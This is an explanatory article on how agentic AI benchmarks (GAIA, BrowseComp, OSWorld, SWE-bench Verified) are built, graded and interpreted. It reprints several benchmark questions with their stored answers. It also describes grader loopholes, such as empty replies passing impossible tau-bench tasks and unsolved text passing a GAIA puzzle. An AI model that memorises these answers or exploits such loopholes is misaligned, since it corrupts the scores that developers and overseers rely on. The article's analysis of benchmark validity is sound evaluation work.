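# What GAIA, BrowseComp, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified Measure: Benchmarks for AI Agents That Browse, Operate Computers and Repair Software

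## What an agentic benchmark consists of

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for an AI agent to carry out, together with a rule for scoring the result. An AI agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works step by step with tools like a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Four of the most cited agentic benchmarks are GAIA, whose questions have one short answer but usually take several tools to reach; BrowseComp, whose questions are about facts that are hard to find and easy to check; OSWorld, in which the agent operates a desktop computer; and SWE-bench Verified, in which it repairs faults in real software.

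AI developers quote scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and the scores can also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Errors in either direction are serious when scores are used this way, because they can lead a developer to overlook a capability or to credit a model with one it lacks.

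### One task from question to grade

Older benchmarks resemble exams. MMLU, for example, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model reads a question and picks an option, and its choice doesn't affect what it sees next. An agentic benchmark instead requires the model to complete a task from end to end, and scores it by comparing the final outcome with a correct one (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

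A question in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agentic benchmark differs from an exam. The question comes with an Excel file listing a local fast-food chain's sales by menu item, and asks for the total sales from food, not including drinks, in US dollars with two decimal places. An exam would print the figures and offer four totals to choose from. The agent, GPT-4 with a tool for running code, receives only the question and the file, so it has to act to find out what the file contains. It first writes a short program that opens the spreadsheet. Once it knows the columns, it writes a second program that adds up the sales of burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream and leaves out soda. It ends the task by answering "$89706.00". The stored answer is 89706.00, and the grader ignores the dollar sign and marks the answer as correct.

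The agent alternates between observing and acting until it decides that it has finished. An early mistake affects later steps. If the agent had counted soda as food, the second program would still have run without an error message, but the total would have been wrong.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) formalizes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the computer is in state sₜ, which covers every file, setting and open window. The agent receives only a partial observation oₜ, such as a screenshot. It chooses an action aₜ, such as clicking a certain pixel, and the computer moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T describes how the software responds. The agent then receives oₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or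 runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A reward function assigns a number from 0 to 1 only at the end, so sensible intermediate steps earn nothing by themselves.

### Task, environment, scaffold, budget and grader

Any benchmark of this kind has five parts. The first is the task, which consists of an instruction, a starting state and a criterion for success. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent starts with the text of a bug report and the code it concerns. An OSWorld task may start with a document open and the work half done, because people often want help in the middle of something. Xie and colleagues prepared 302 different starting states for their 369 tasks.

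The environment is what the agent acts on. GAIA and BrowseComp use the live web, SWE-bench Verified uses a code repository, and OSWorld uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. An evaluator can reset a virtual machine to a saved snapshot, so every run starts from the same state, except for any outside websites the task needs. Because nobody can reset the web, Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark makers to freeze the environment on release and not to rely on sites that keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a variant of BrowseComp, replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which also lets researchers test the model and the search tool separately.

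The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software that turns a language model into an agent. It supplies the prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and determines how much of the history the model receives. In the first OSWorld experiments, the model received only its three most recent observations and actions. A scaffold may also trigger retries or divide the work among several models.

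The budget limits how many steps, how much time or how many attempts the agent gets. An agent's score can depend heavily on the number of attempts and on whether all of them must succeed or only one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row, and a 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

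Last comes the grader, the program, test suite or judge model that decides whether the agent did the task.

A score measures this whole combination, and changing parts other than the model can change it greatly. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% when it was given a better search tool, and it needed fewer searches. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA grades the system as a whole and does not trace an error to, say, the browser or the image reader. They argue that future models may do the work of such tools themselves, so a benchmark should not assume today's division between model and tools. Grading the whole system seems right for someone choosing a finished product, but it makes progress in models harder to track, since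 a higher score may come from a better scaffold alone.

### How a grader decides

The simplest grader compares the agent's reply with a short stored answer. GAIA uses what Mialon and colleagues call "quasi exact match", in which a program standardizes the format according to whether the answer is a number, a few words or a list, and then checks that the two match. BrowseComp also compares replies with a reference answer. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), its questions have a single short answer that should not change over time. This kind of grading is fast and cheap, but it doesn't work for much of what people ask of an assistant, such as a travel plan or a summary of conflicting evidence, because no such answer exists.

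OSWorld's graders check the end state, meaning the condition of files, settings and applications when the agent stops. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, a script fetches the browser's cookie data and checks whether the Amazon ones are gone. The agent's own account of its work does not affect the score. Anthropic illustrates the same principle with an agent that may report it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. This method is laborious because different tasks need different checks. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 separate evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task developing and examining the evaluation.

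For code, the grader can run software tests, small programs that call the code with a known input and check the result. SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of tests, and the agent sees neither. Tests in the first group failed before the human developers' original repair and passed after it, and the agent's repair must make them pass too. Tests in the second group passed both before and after that repair, and they must still pass after the agent's repair, to check that it hasn't broken something else.

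None of these methods grades the steps the agent took. Mialon and colleagues explain that different paths can lead to a correct answer and that there is no simple way to grade them. Ignoring the steps is fair to an agent that finds an unexpected method, but it also gives full marks for a lucky guess.

### Terms for reading a score

A false rejection occurs when the grader marks a correct result as wrong. Suppose the stored answer is "The Hague" and the agent replies "Den Haag", the city's Dutch name. A grader that requires an exact match would mark the reply wrong, and the agent's score would understate what it can do.

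A false acceptance is the opposite error, in which a wrong or incomplete result passes. For example, if the task is to rename all 40 photos in a folder but the script checks only the first, an agent that renames only that photo gets full marks.

The human baseline is the success rate of people who attempt the same tasks under stated conditions. If office workers with twenty minutes per task complete 70% of a set of spreadsheet problems, the baseline is 70% for that group and time limit. It would be different for accountants with an afternoon.

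Contamination means that a model was trained on the benchmark's tasks or answers. If someone posts an answer key on a forum and a developer later trains a model on a copy of that forum, the model may recite the answers without doing the work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoBrowseComp* that fixed question sets are especially exposed because the questions stay the same while the training data keep growing.

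A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish models. For example, systems that solve 96, 97 and 97 out of 100 tasks are practically level. If three of the stored answers are wrong, no system can score above 97 by answering correctly.

### The four benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Released | Maker | Tasks | Environment | What the grader checks | Human baseline |
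|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2023 (conference paper 2024) | Meta AI, Hugging Face, AutoGPT | 466 | Live web and attached files | Short answer | 92% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | University of Hong Kong with Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon and Waterloo | 369 | Virtual machine running Ubuntu | End state | 72.36% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI with the makers of SWE-bench | 500 | Python code repositories | Software tests | Not measured |
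| BrowseComp | April 2025 | OpenAI | 1,266 | Live web | Short answer | 29.2% solved within two hours; about 25% correct |

The XLANG research group, which maintains OSWorld, records on its *OSWorld* website a major repair of the tasks in July 2025 and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. XLANG also lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which is why some OSWorld scores refer to 361 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best scores rose from 40% to over 80% within a year, according to Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

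The human baselines are not directly comparable. GAIA's 92% is an estimate from the annotators who checked the questions while the benchmark was being built. OSWorld's figure comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the software before, so daily users might well do better. For BrowseComp, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that people attempted 1,255 of the questions and solved 29.2% of them within two hours, and that 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 25% in the table. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software developers estimate how long each repair would take, but did not have anyone attempt the whole set. OpenAI expects a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100%.

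An agent that scores 80% on both benchmarks is above the human figure on OSWorld and below it on GAIA, and these comparisons depend as much on which people were tested as on the agent.

A benchmark score measures the intended ability when two conditions described by Zhu and colleagues hold. Task validity requires that an agent can do the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. These conditions can fail, as they did in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. There, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, and the correct response is to change nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed those tasks, and that its score of 38% beat that of an agent built on GPT-4o.

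A model can also score well on a browsing benchmark by remembering answers instead of searching for them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, one of several models tested on BrowseComp questions without search tools, still answered 44.5% correctly when given four attempts at each. On newer questions that Wang and colleagues built around facts from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and only 9.0% without them. The two results are not a controlled comparison because the models and the number of attempts differ, but they make it hard to treat a BrowseComp score as a measure of search skill alone. To interpret a score on any of the four benchmarks, readers need to know what a system must be able to do to score well and what else could produce the same score.

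## Questions with one short answer that take several tools: GAIA

GAIA (from "General AI Assistants") consists of 466 questions that most adults would understand at once but could rarely answer without looking things up. In one question from Mialon and colleagues, the agent has to identify the fruits in a painting, identify a ship from film trivia, find a menu from 1949, and list the fruits that appear in both the painting and the menu, clockwise from the top of the painting.

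When GAIA came out in November 2023, researchers usually responded to better models by writing exams that were harder for people, with questions from law, medicine or the sciences. Mialon and colleagues objected that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a language model. GPT-4 reportedly scored 86.4% on MMLU, where people without specialist training score 34.5%. They also objected that fewer people can grade the answers as the questions get harder. Researchers have kept writing harder exams, and models have kept catching up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI and to favour human experts.

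In GAIA, each step is easy, but getting all of them right is hard. An agent that performs each step correctly 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes will get through ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). People do better at such tasks partly because they notice when they have opened the wrong page and go back. Mialon and colleagues call this robustness, and argue that artificial general intelligence depends on a machine being as robust as the average person.

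### Writing and checking the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from the company Surge AI, who wrote more. Each question had to rely on a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia or an attached file. The answer had to be short, stay the same over time and not appear in plain text on the internet. The writer of each question also recorded the steps and tools used to answer it and how long this took.

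Two other annotators then independently answered each of 623 draft questions. Both agreed with the writer on 55% of the drafts, and both disagreed on 18%. After discounting cases where one of the two had made a mistake, Mialon and colleagues judged 68% of the drafts sound and repaired or removed the rest. They estimate that each question took two hours of work in total.

Many of the faults were ambiguities the writer had not noticed, such as failing to say which version of a web page to use. Preventing them makes some questions sound unnatural. In one, the assistant must work out how far the butterfat content of a pictured pint of ice cream is from the US federal standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". A real user would ask something vaguer, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left citing and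 choosing sources out of GAIA because both are difficult to grade.

The questions come in three levels, based on how the annotators solved them:

- Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions) needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions) may need any number of steps and tools.

These definitions are loose, since one Level 1 question, about enrollment in a clinical trial on acne, took its annotator eight steps, though only one tool, a web browser. Only 47% of Level 3 drafts were sound as first written, compared with 75% at Level 1, so the questions that are hardest for agents are also the hardest for people to write without ambiguity.

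According to the annotators, 355 of the 466 questions require web browsing, 154 require some form of computation, 138 involve images, audio or video, and 129 require reading various file types. Another 32 need no tools. Some of these are puzzles, and GPT-4 did badly on them. When it was given a list of the pieces found from a broken-up Rubik's cube, it said the missing piece was red and yellow, but the correct answer was green and white.

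All the questions are public, but most of the answers are withheld. The paper describes 166 questions with public answers and 300 with withheld ones, but the released files have 165 and 301, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts. Developers test their systems on the 165 questions with public answers, called the validation set. For the other 301, the test set, they submit their answers to Hugging Face, which scores them and publishes a leaderboard.

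### One question, step by step

A Level 3 question in the validation set is about a trip on the Washington metro in 2022. A traveller at the National Air and Space Museum east of the Potomac River wants to reach Fire Station 301 DCA ARFF, but goes the wrong way and ends up at the metro station closest to Cleveland Elementary School. The task is to work out how many metro stations away the original destination is, without changing lines. The stored answer is 8.

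*OWL* (2025), a paper on a system that divides work among several agents, includes the annotator's solution. There are two museums of that name, so the annotator used a map to establish that the one east of the river is in Washington, not Virginia. This step takes spatial reasoning as well as search. The annotator then looked up the fire station, which is nearest to the Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport stop, and the school, which is nearest to Shaw-Howard University. If the search had returned a Cleveland Elementary School in another city, the later steps would have been wrong. The annotator next used the transit agency's 2022 map, which an agent must either read as an image or find in text form. The Yellow Line serves both stations, and the annotator counted eight stops along it.

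The *OWL* agent found the correct line and noted that the two stations were numbers 9 and 17 on it, but it answered 7. Its planning component had changed the question to how many stations lie *between* the two, which leaves out the destination. GAIA gives this answer no credit, the same as an empty reply. An agent that chose the wrong museum could still have given the correct answer, 8, because the count starts at Shaw-Howard University and does not depend on the museum.

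*OWL* classifies 52 such failures. Limited tools, mostly those for browsing and for handling images, audio and video, caused 17 of them, and bad planning caused 11. The model invented a fact in only one. So at that time a better browser or video reader could have raised a GAIA score considerably without any change in the model's reasoning.

### How the grader matches answers

Hugging Face's scoring code contains the detailed rules for GAIA's quasi exact match, which gives no partial credit. If the stored answer is a number, the code deletes any dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the reply, and the two numbers must then be exactly equal. For the clinical trial, whose stored answer is 90, "90" passes and "90 participants" fails, because the code can't convert the second reply into a number. If the stored answer is a list, the reply must contain the same items in the same order. For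 other text, the code ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation, so "saint petersburg" matches "Saint Petersburg", but "St. Petersburg" does not.

Agents receive formatting instructions with every question, which prevents most false rejections, but a wrong instruction can cause one. A Level 3 example in the paper asks which astronaut in a certain NASA group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The stored answer is "White; 5876", but the first version of the paper printed the question with an instruction to use commas as thousands separators. The scoring code splits lists at commas as well as semicolons, so it would have read "White; 5,876" as three items instead of two and marked it wrong. After a reader pointed out the mismatch, Mialon and colleagues explained that the instruction came from an older version of the dataset and removed it from the paper.

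The grading code can also accept a wrong answer. One validation question presents a string of letters and asks for the sentence hidden in it, "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." Solving it means putting spaces in the right places, but the grader removes all spaces before comparing answers. An agent can therefore pass by returning the puzzle text unsolved, as the user amedhat pointed out in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*. A member of the GAIA team first replied that the spacing did not matter for their data, then conceded the point. Removing spaces is sensible for most answers, and the flaw affects very few questions.

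### People at 92%, GPT-4 at 15%

In the original experiments, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, reading files and so on) scored 15% overall, with 30.3% at Level 1, 9.7% at Level 2 and zero at Level 3. GPT-4's score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because Mialon and colleagues chose suitable plugins by hand for each question. They also typed the questions into a search engine. The first page of results contained the answer for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none of the others, which supports their claim that the answers could not simply be looked up on the web.

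The annotators behind the human score took about 7 minutes per question at Level 1 and 18 at Level 3. Their score counts only questions that passed the check, which required at least one of the two checkers to agree with the writer, so it could not have fallen below 50%. The 92% figure therefore describes questions selected partly because people could answer them.

A reader on the paper's Hugging Face page raised a different objection, about the annotators' education. Of the annotators, 61% had a bachelor's degree, 26% a master's and 17% a doctorate (the published figures total more than 100%). Among Americans aged 25 and over in 2022, 23% had a bachelor's as their highest degree and 14% an advanced one. Mialon and colleagues accepted that the groups probably differ, but replied that the questions require basic abilities such as planning and tool use, not expert knowledge, and that most human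 errors were lapses of attention like misreading or mistyping. That seems a fair defence of the questions but a weaker one of the comparison with "the average human", because graduates practise tasks like navigating a trial registry or matching job applicants in a spreadsheet to a list of requirements. The 92% is best read as the score of educated Americans who were paid to answer carefully.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

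Published GAIA scores often mix results from the validation set and the withheld test set. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, published in March 2025, gives about 35% as the best score on the test set. OpenAI's deep research agent is often quoted at 67.36%, but that result is for the validation set, according to Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation*. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists the score in the same column as test-set scores.

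The most systematic results on the 165 validation questions come from a Princeton group that runs many models under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 runs with 14 models and two scaffolds. The best run used Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8% and cost $666. A run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within a point of that for $122. These runs used models from 2025 and are weak evidence about today's models. Hugging Face has since closed its leaderboard for the validation set as "no longer informative". The answers are public, and an agent with a browser may find them.

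Scores on the withheld set went much higher. By April 2026, Steel.dev listed fifteen entries between 88.37% and 92.36%, a difference of 12 questions. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated June 3, 2026, is a system from the company CustomGPT.ai that answered 281 of 301 questions correctly (93.36%).

| Who or what answered | Questions | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
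| Annotators, 2023 | Those that passed checking | 92% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | All 466 | 15% | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 in Princeton's scaffold, 2025 | 165 validation | 64.8% | 71.7% | 67.4% | 42.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 301 withheld | 93.4% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The leaderboard lists CustomGPT.ai at 87.76% on Level 3, but the company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 89.80%. The two scores differ by one question, and only the company's figure is consistent with the total of 281.

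GAIA is saturated, and the order of the top systems means little. The June leader answered only three more questions correctly than the best entries of April. Teams also learn their score after each submission and can keep whichever version scored higher. One team, JoinAI, went from 86.71% to 90.7% over four listed versions. Some of that gain is surely real improvement, but some may come from picking the top scorer among systems that are about equally good.

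The scores are also hard to credit to any one model. CustomGPT.ai's entry combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model and a small model that assigns the work. In Princeton's runs, GPT-5 as the main model scored 62.8% on the validation set. The two results come from different question sets, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that much of the rise came from better tools, checking and division of labour around models that already existed in 2025.

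### Wrong answers and changing sources

Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong answers stored in GAIA itself. In 2025, users of the dataset's discussion page on Hugging Face disputed the stored answers to four validation questions, and another thread reported wrong answers in several tasks. These reports are unconfirmed. If all four disputed answers are wrong, an agent that answered every question correctly would lose 2.4 percentage points on the validation set. Outsiders can't check the withheld answers, so some of the 20 questions that the leading system missed may also have faulty answers.

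Web pages can also change after a question is written. Naming a date or a page version, as in the ice cream question, protects against edits but not against deletion. One Level 3 question asks for the airflow of two computer fans called the Cheater and the Cheater Beater. The annotator found the figures in a table shown in a YouTube video, and the question might become unanswerable if the channel removed the video.

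Mialon and colleagues predicted in 2023 that GAIA would decay in this way, or through models learning the answers in training. They suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year. The withheld set still had 301 questions in June 2026, so it seems nobody has removed any.

### Was solving GAIA a milestone?

Mialon and colleagues wrote that GAIA, "if solved, would represent a milestone in AI research", and that a system able to solve it would arguably count as a competent general AI. In 2023 the best system answered no Level 3 questions. Systems now match the annotators at all three levels, on questions whose answers the organisers withheld. This is a real milestone in the sense that finding facts in several places and media and combining them correctly is no longer a serious weakness of AI agents.

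The larger claim has held up less well. Mialon and colleagues distinguish full automation from partial automation, in which a person still has to watch for errors, and they note that a 1% difference in the error rate can separate the two. A system that gets 20 of 301 answers wrong, with no indication of which ones, provides only partial automation. On its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Princeton HAL accordingly treats GAIA as a test of reliability as well as accuracy, including whether an agent gets consistent results when it repeats a task and whether its stated confidence is justified.

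GAIA also covers only part of what an assistant does. The agent reads, clicks and calculates, but never has to post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting, because Mialon and colleagues did not want agents to spam real websites. All the questions are in English, and none changes while the agent is working on it.

### What Gaia2 changed

Meta and Hugging Face released a successor, Gaia2, in September 2025. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) describes the original as read-only and Gaia2 as read-and-write. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts, shopping and other apps, and it has to change things there, for example by updating contacts or ordering a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes. Some requests are ambiguous or contradictory, and the agent should ask for clarification. Some tools are designed to fail. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced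 Gaia2, reports 800 scenarios plus 320 variants. In some variants, another AI agent replaces an app, and the first agent has to negotiate with it.

Time also passes in Gaia2 whether or not the agent acts. A new email can arrive halfway through a task and make the original plan wrong, and an agent that thinks for too long can miss a deadline. A single stored answer isn't enough to grade such tasks, so a verifier checks the actions that change something, such as sending a message (*Gaia2*, 2026). Part of the checking relies on a judge model, which makes grading less simple than GAIA's exact match. Gaia2 also replaces the live web with a simulated phone, so its scenarios don't decay as web pages do, but they are less realistic.

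In the first results, from September 2025, the best models had nearly solved the search and simple execution tasks. They did much worse when requests were ambiguous, circumstances changed or tools failed, and worst on tasks that depended on timing. Hugging Face concluded that performance on search and instruction following "is not a good proxy" for performance on tasks closer to real life. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* adds that stronger reasoning often makes an agent slower and so less able to finish urgent tasks on time. GAIA does not show this trade-off because it sets no deadline, so an agent that takes an hour to find the right answer scores the same as one that takes a minute.

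## Facts that are hard to find and easy to check: BrowseComp

Most GAIA questions make it fairly clear where to look, but BrowseComp questions are deliberately written to obscure this. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025, when models with fast browsing tools had already saturated SimpleQA, an older test of looking up single facts. An agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites to answer one question, according to InfoQ.

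BrowseComp's question writers start from a fact and work backwards, combining several loose clues that together point to it. A solver has to search through a great many candidates to find the answer, but anyone who already has it can check it against the clues in minutes.

### How the clues narrow the candidates

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the principle in *Bathys*, a report on training search agents, with a question about films. They describe three actors by one role each (Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and Charlie Croker in the 1969 *Italian Job*) and ask when the film with all three came out. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them leave more than one possible year, because Hardy and Caine were also both in *Inception* (2010), Hardy and Oldman in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), and Oldman and Caine in *Batman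 Begins* (2005). Only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the sets of films that satisfy each clue, the question has a single answer when C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ contains exactly one film.

That question is easy because its clues name films and characters. A real BrowseComp question that Chen and colleagues reprint names nothing at all. It asks for the full name of an actor who fits five clues:

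- The father was born between 1921 and 1929.
- The father married between 1941 and 1949.
- The actor was born between 1951 and 1959.
- The actor went to a school founded between 1941 and 1949.
- The actor married between 1976 and 1984 and had two children as of 2023.

The stored answer is Rishi Kapoor, a star of Hindi cinema. Most of the clues can be checked in his biography. Kapoor was born in 1952 and married in 1980, and his father, Raj Kapoor, was born in 1924. But an agent that doesn't have the name faces thousands of people across the world's film industries who fit the clue about the actor's birth. The family clues rule out many of them, but only after the agent has looked up each person's parents, marriage and children. Checking the school clue takes another search for each remaining candidate.

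Typing the whole question into a search engine doesn't help much, because a search engine looks for pages that resemble the query, and a page about Kapoor gives exact dates rather than ranges. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the variant with a fixed collection of documents, tested this by using each complete question as a single query. BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, placed only 1.2% of the relevant documents among its first five results and 4.7% among its first hundred. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural search engine that compares meanings, the figures were 14.5% and 47.7%. These searches covered only about 100,000 documents, a tiny fraction of the web.

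An agent therefore has to break the question up, guess at possible answers and discard most of them. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a paper on making websites easier for AI to use, reports that in 33 of 63 failures, the agent found no source that satisfied every clue and declined to answer. In most of the others, it settled on an answer that satisfied only some of the clues. BrowseComp scores both outcomes as wrong.

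### Rules for the 1,266 questions

Human trainers wrote all the questions, and each answer had to be indisputable. To make sure the questions were hard, the trainers checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for any of five different Google searches. They also checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent all failed to answer. The questions were supposed to take most people more than ten minutes. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a later search benchmark, if another person found the answer faster than that, the trainer who wrote the question had to revise it and add criteria.

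Choosing questions that certain models fail partly explains those models' low scores on the finished benchmark. The released version of deep research nevertheless solved around half of the questions in OpenAI's first tests.

### What people managed in two hours

The human trial confirms that the questions are hard. People attempted 1,255 questions, answered about 367 within two hours and gave up on the other 888, or 70.8%. About 317 of their answers matched the stored ones. In the remaining 50 or so cases, the person or the stored answer may have been wrong, or the question may have had two correct answers. The published figures don't show how often each happened.

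*LiveBrowseComp* reports a second trial with almost the same result. Its annotators could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

### Grading and stated confidence

A judge model compares each reply with the stored answer. The official protocol uses GPT-4o, which marks each reply as correct or incorrect, according to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026). Some evaluators use a different judge. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade Claude Opus 5.

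A judge model can accept some answers that GAIA's string matching would reject. This matters because some stored answers are misspelled. Chen and colleagues found "Arumah Oteh" for Arunma Oteh and "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. An exact match would have marked the correct spellings wrong. Other cases require more discretion. For the stored answer "Parle", their judge accepted "Parle-G (Parle Products)", which names a product and its parent company, though a stricter judge might have rejected it.

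BrowseComp also asks the agent to state, as a percentage, how confident it is in its answer. Evaluators use these percentages to measure calibration, meaning how well an agent's confidence matches its actual accuracy. The method comes from Humanity's Last Exam. It sorts the N answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

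calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in half of its answers and gets 60% of them right. It states 50% confidence in the other half and gets 50% of them right. Its calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0²), or about 21%.

In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, GPT-5 with the better search engine had a calibration error of 9%. The older gpt-4.1 with BM25 answered only 15% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 69%, so it was usually very confident in its wrong answers. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the error of the open model gpt-oss-20B fell from 36% to 28%, but that of the larger gpt-oss-120B stayed at about 40%.

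### Answers the author never found

The person who writes an inverted question knows that the stored answer satisfies every clue. To confirm that no other answer does, they would have to do the same extensive search as the agent, so BrowseComp questions are hard to proofread for the same reason they are hard to answer.

The question about the actor has this fault. Chen and colleagues found that Matthew Modine, an American actor, also fits all five clues. The question specifies only that the actor "went to a school", and Modine attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, which opened in 1949. He may be the better answer, since Kapoor died in 2020 and the last clue describes the actor's children as of 2023. An agent that answers "Matthew Modine" satisfies every clue, but a judge that follows the stored answer will mark it wrong. Chen and colleagues counted both names as correct.

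They came across this case while grading and did not search the whole benchmark for others, so nobody knows how many there are. Later question writers have tried to prevent the problem. For *LiveBrowseComp*, several language models proposed a wide range of possible answers to each question, and people checked whether any besides the stored one satisfied all the clues. Chen and colleagues had an agent look for rival answers before it saw the stored one. Both methods should catch many ambiguous questions, but they can only rule out answers that a person or model has proposed.

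### More searching and more attempts

Agents that keep searching tend to score higher on BrowseComp. On the fixed collection, gpt-oss-20B with the better search engine made about 2 searches per question at low effort and scored 13.4%. At medium effort it made 14 searches and scored 29.9%, and at high effort it made 24 and scored 34.6%. The score rose by over 16 points with the first 12 extra searches and by less than 5 with the next 10. Higher effort also makes the model think for longer, so the searches alone may not explain the gains.

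Repeated attempts also help. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, MiniMax M2.5 answered 60.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly in an average attempt and 73.0% correctly in at least one of four attempts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 61.4% and 69.8%. The higher figures are an upper limit on the accuracy a user could get from four attempts, because a user with four different answers still has to choose one. Choosing should be easier on BrowseComp than on most tasks, since each answer can be checked against the clues. Chen and colleagues make use of this by having their agent review its own evidence and try again if the evidence is inadequate.

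Several agents can also work on a question together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten copies scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The copies could message each other, and each could process up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The team also worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. Costs rose with the number of agents, so the main benefit of a large team is probably speed.

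### BrowseComp-Plus: separating the search engine from the agent

In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same documents and the researchers know which ones are relevant, so they can tell whether an agent failed because it searched badly or because its search engine returned poor results.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question along with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers could not download all the pages. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that supported each clue, looked for missing evidence themselves, and kept 830 questions. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with evidence, of which 2.9 contain the answer. A document may contain the answer only implicitly.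 For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, the document may be a list of publications that the agent has to count.

The researchers also added documents meant to mislead an agent. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results, about 76 documents per question. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of the five best matches.

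| Model | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question* | Share of evidence found* | Score when given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% | Not reported |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | 73.2% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | 50.8% | Not reported |
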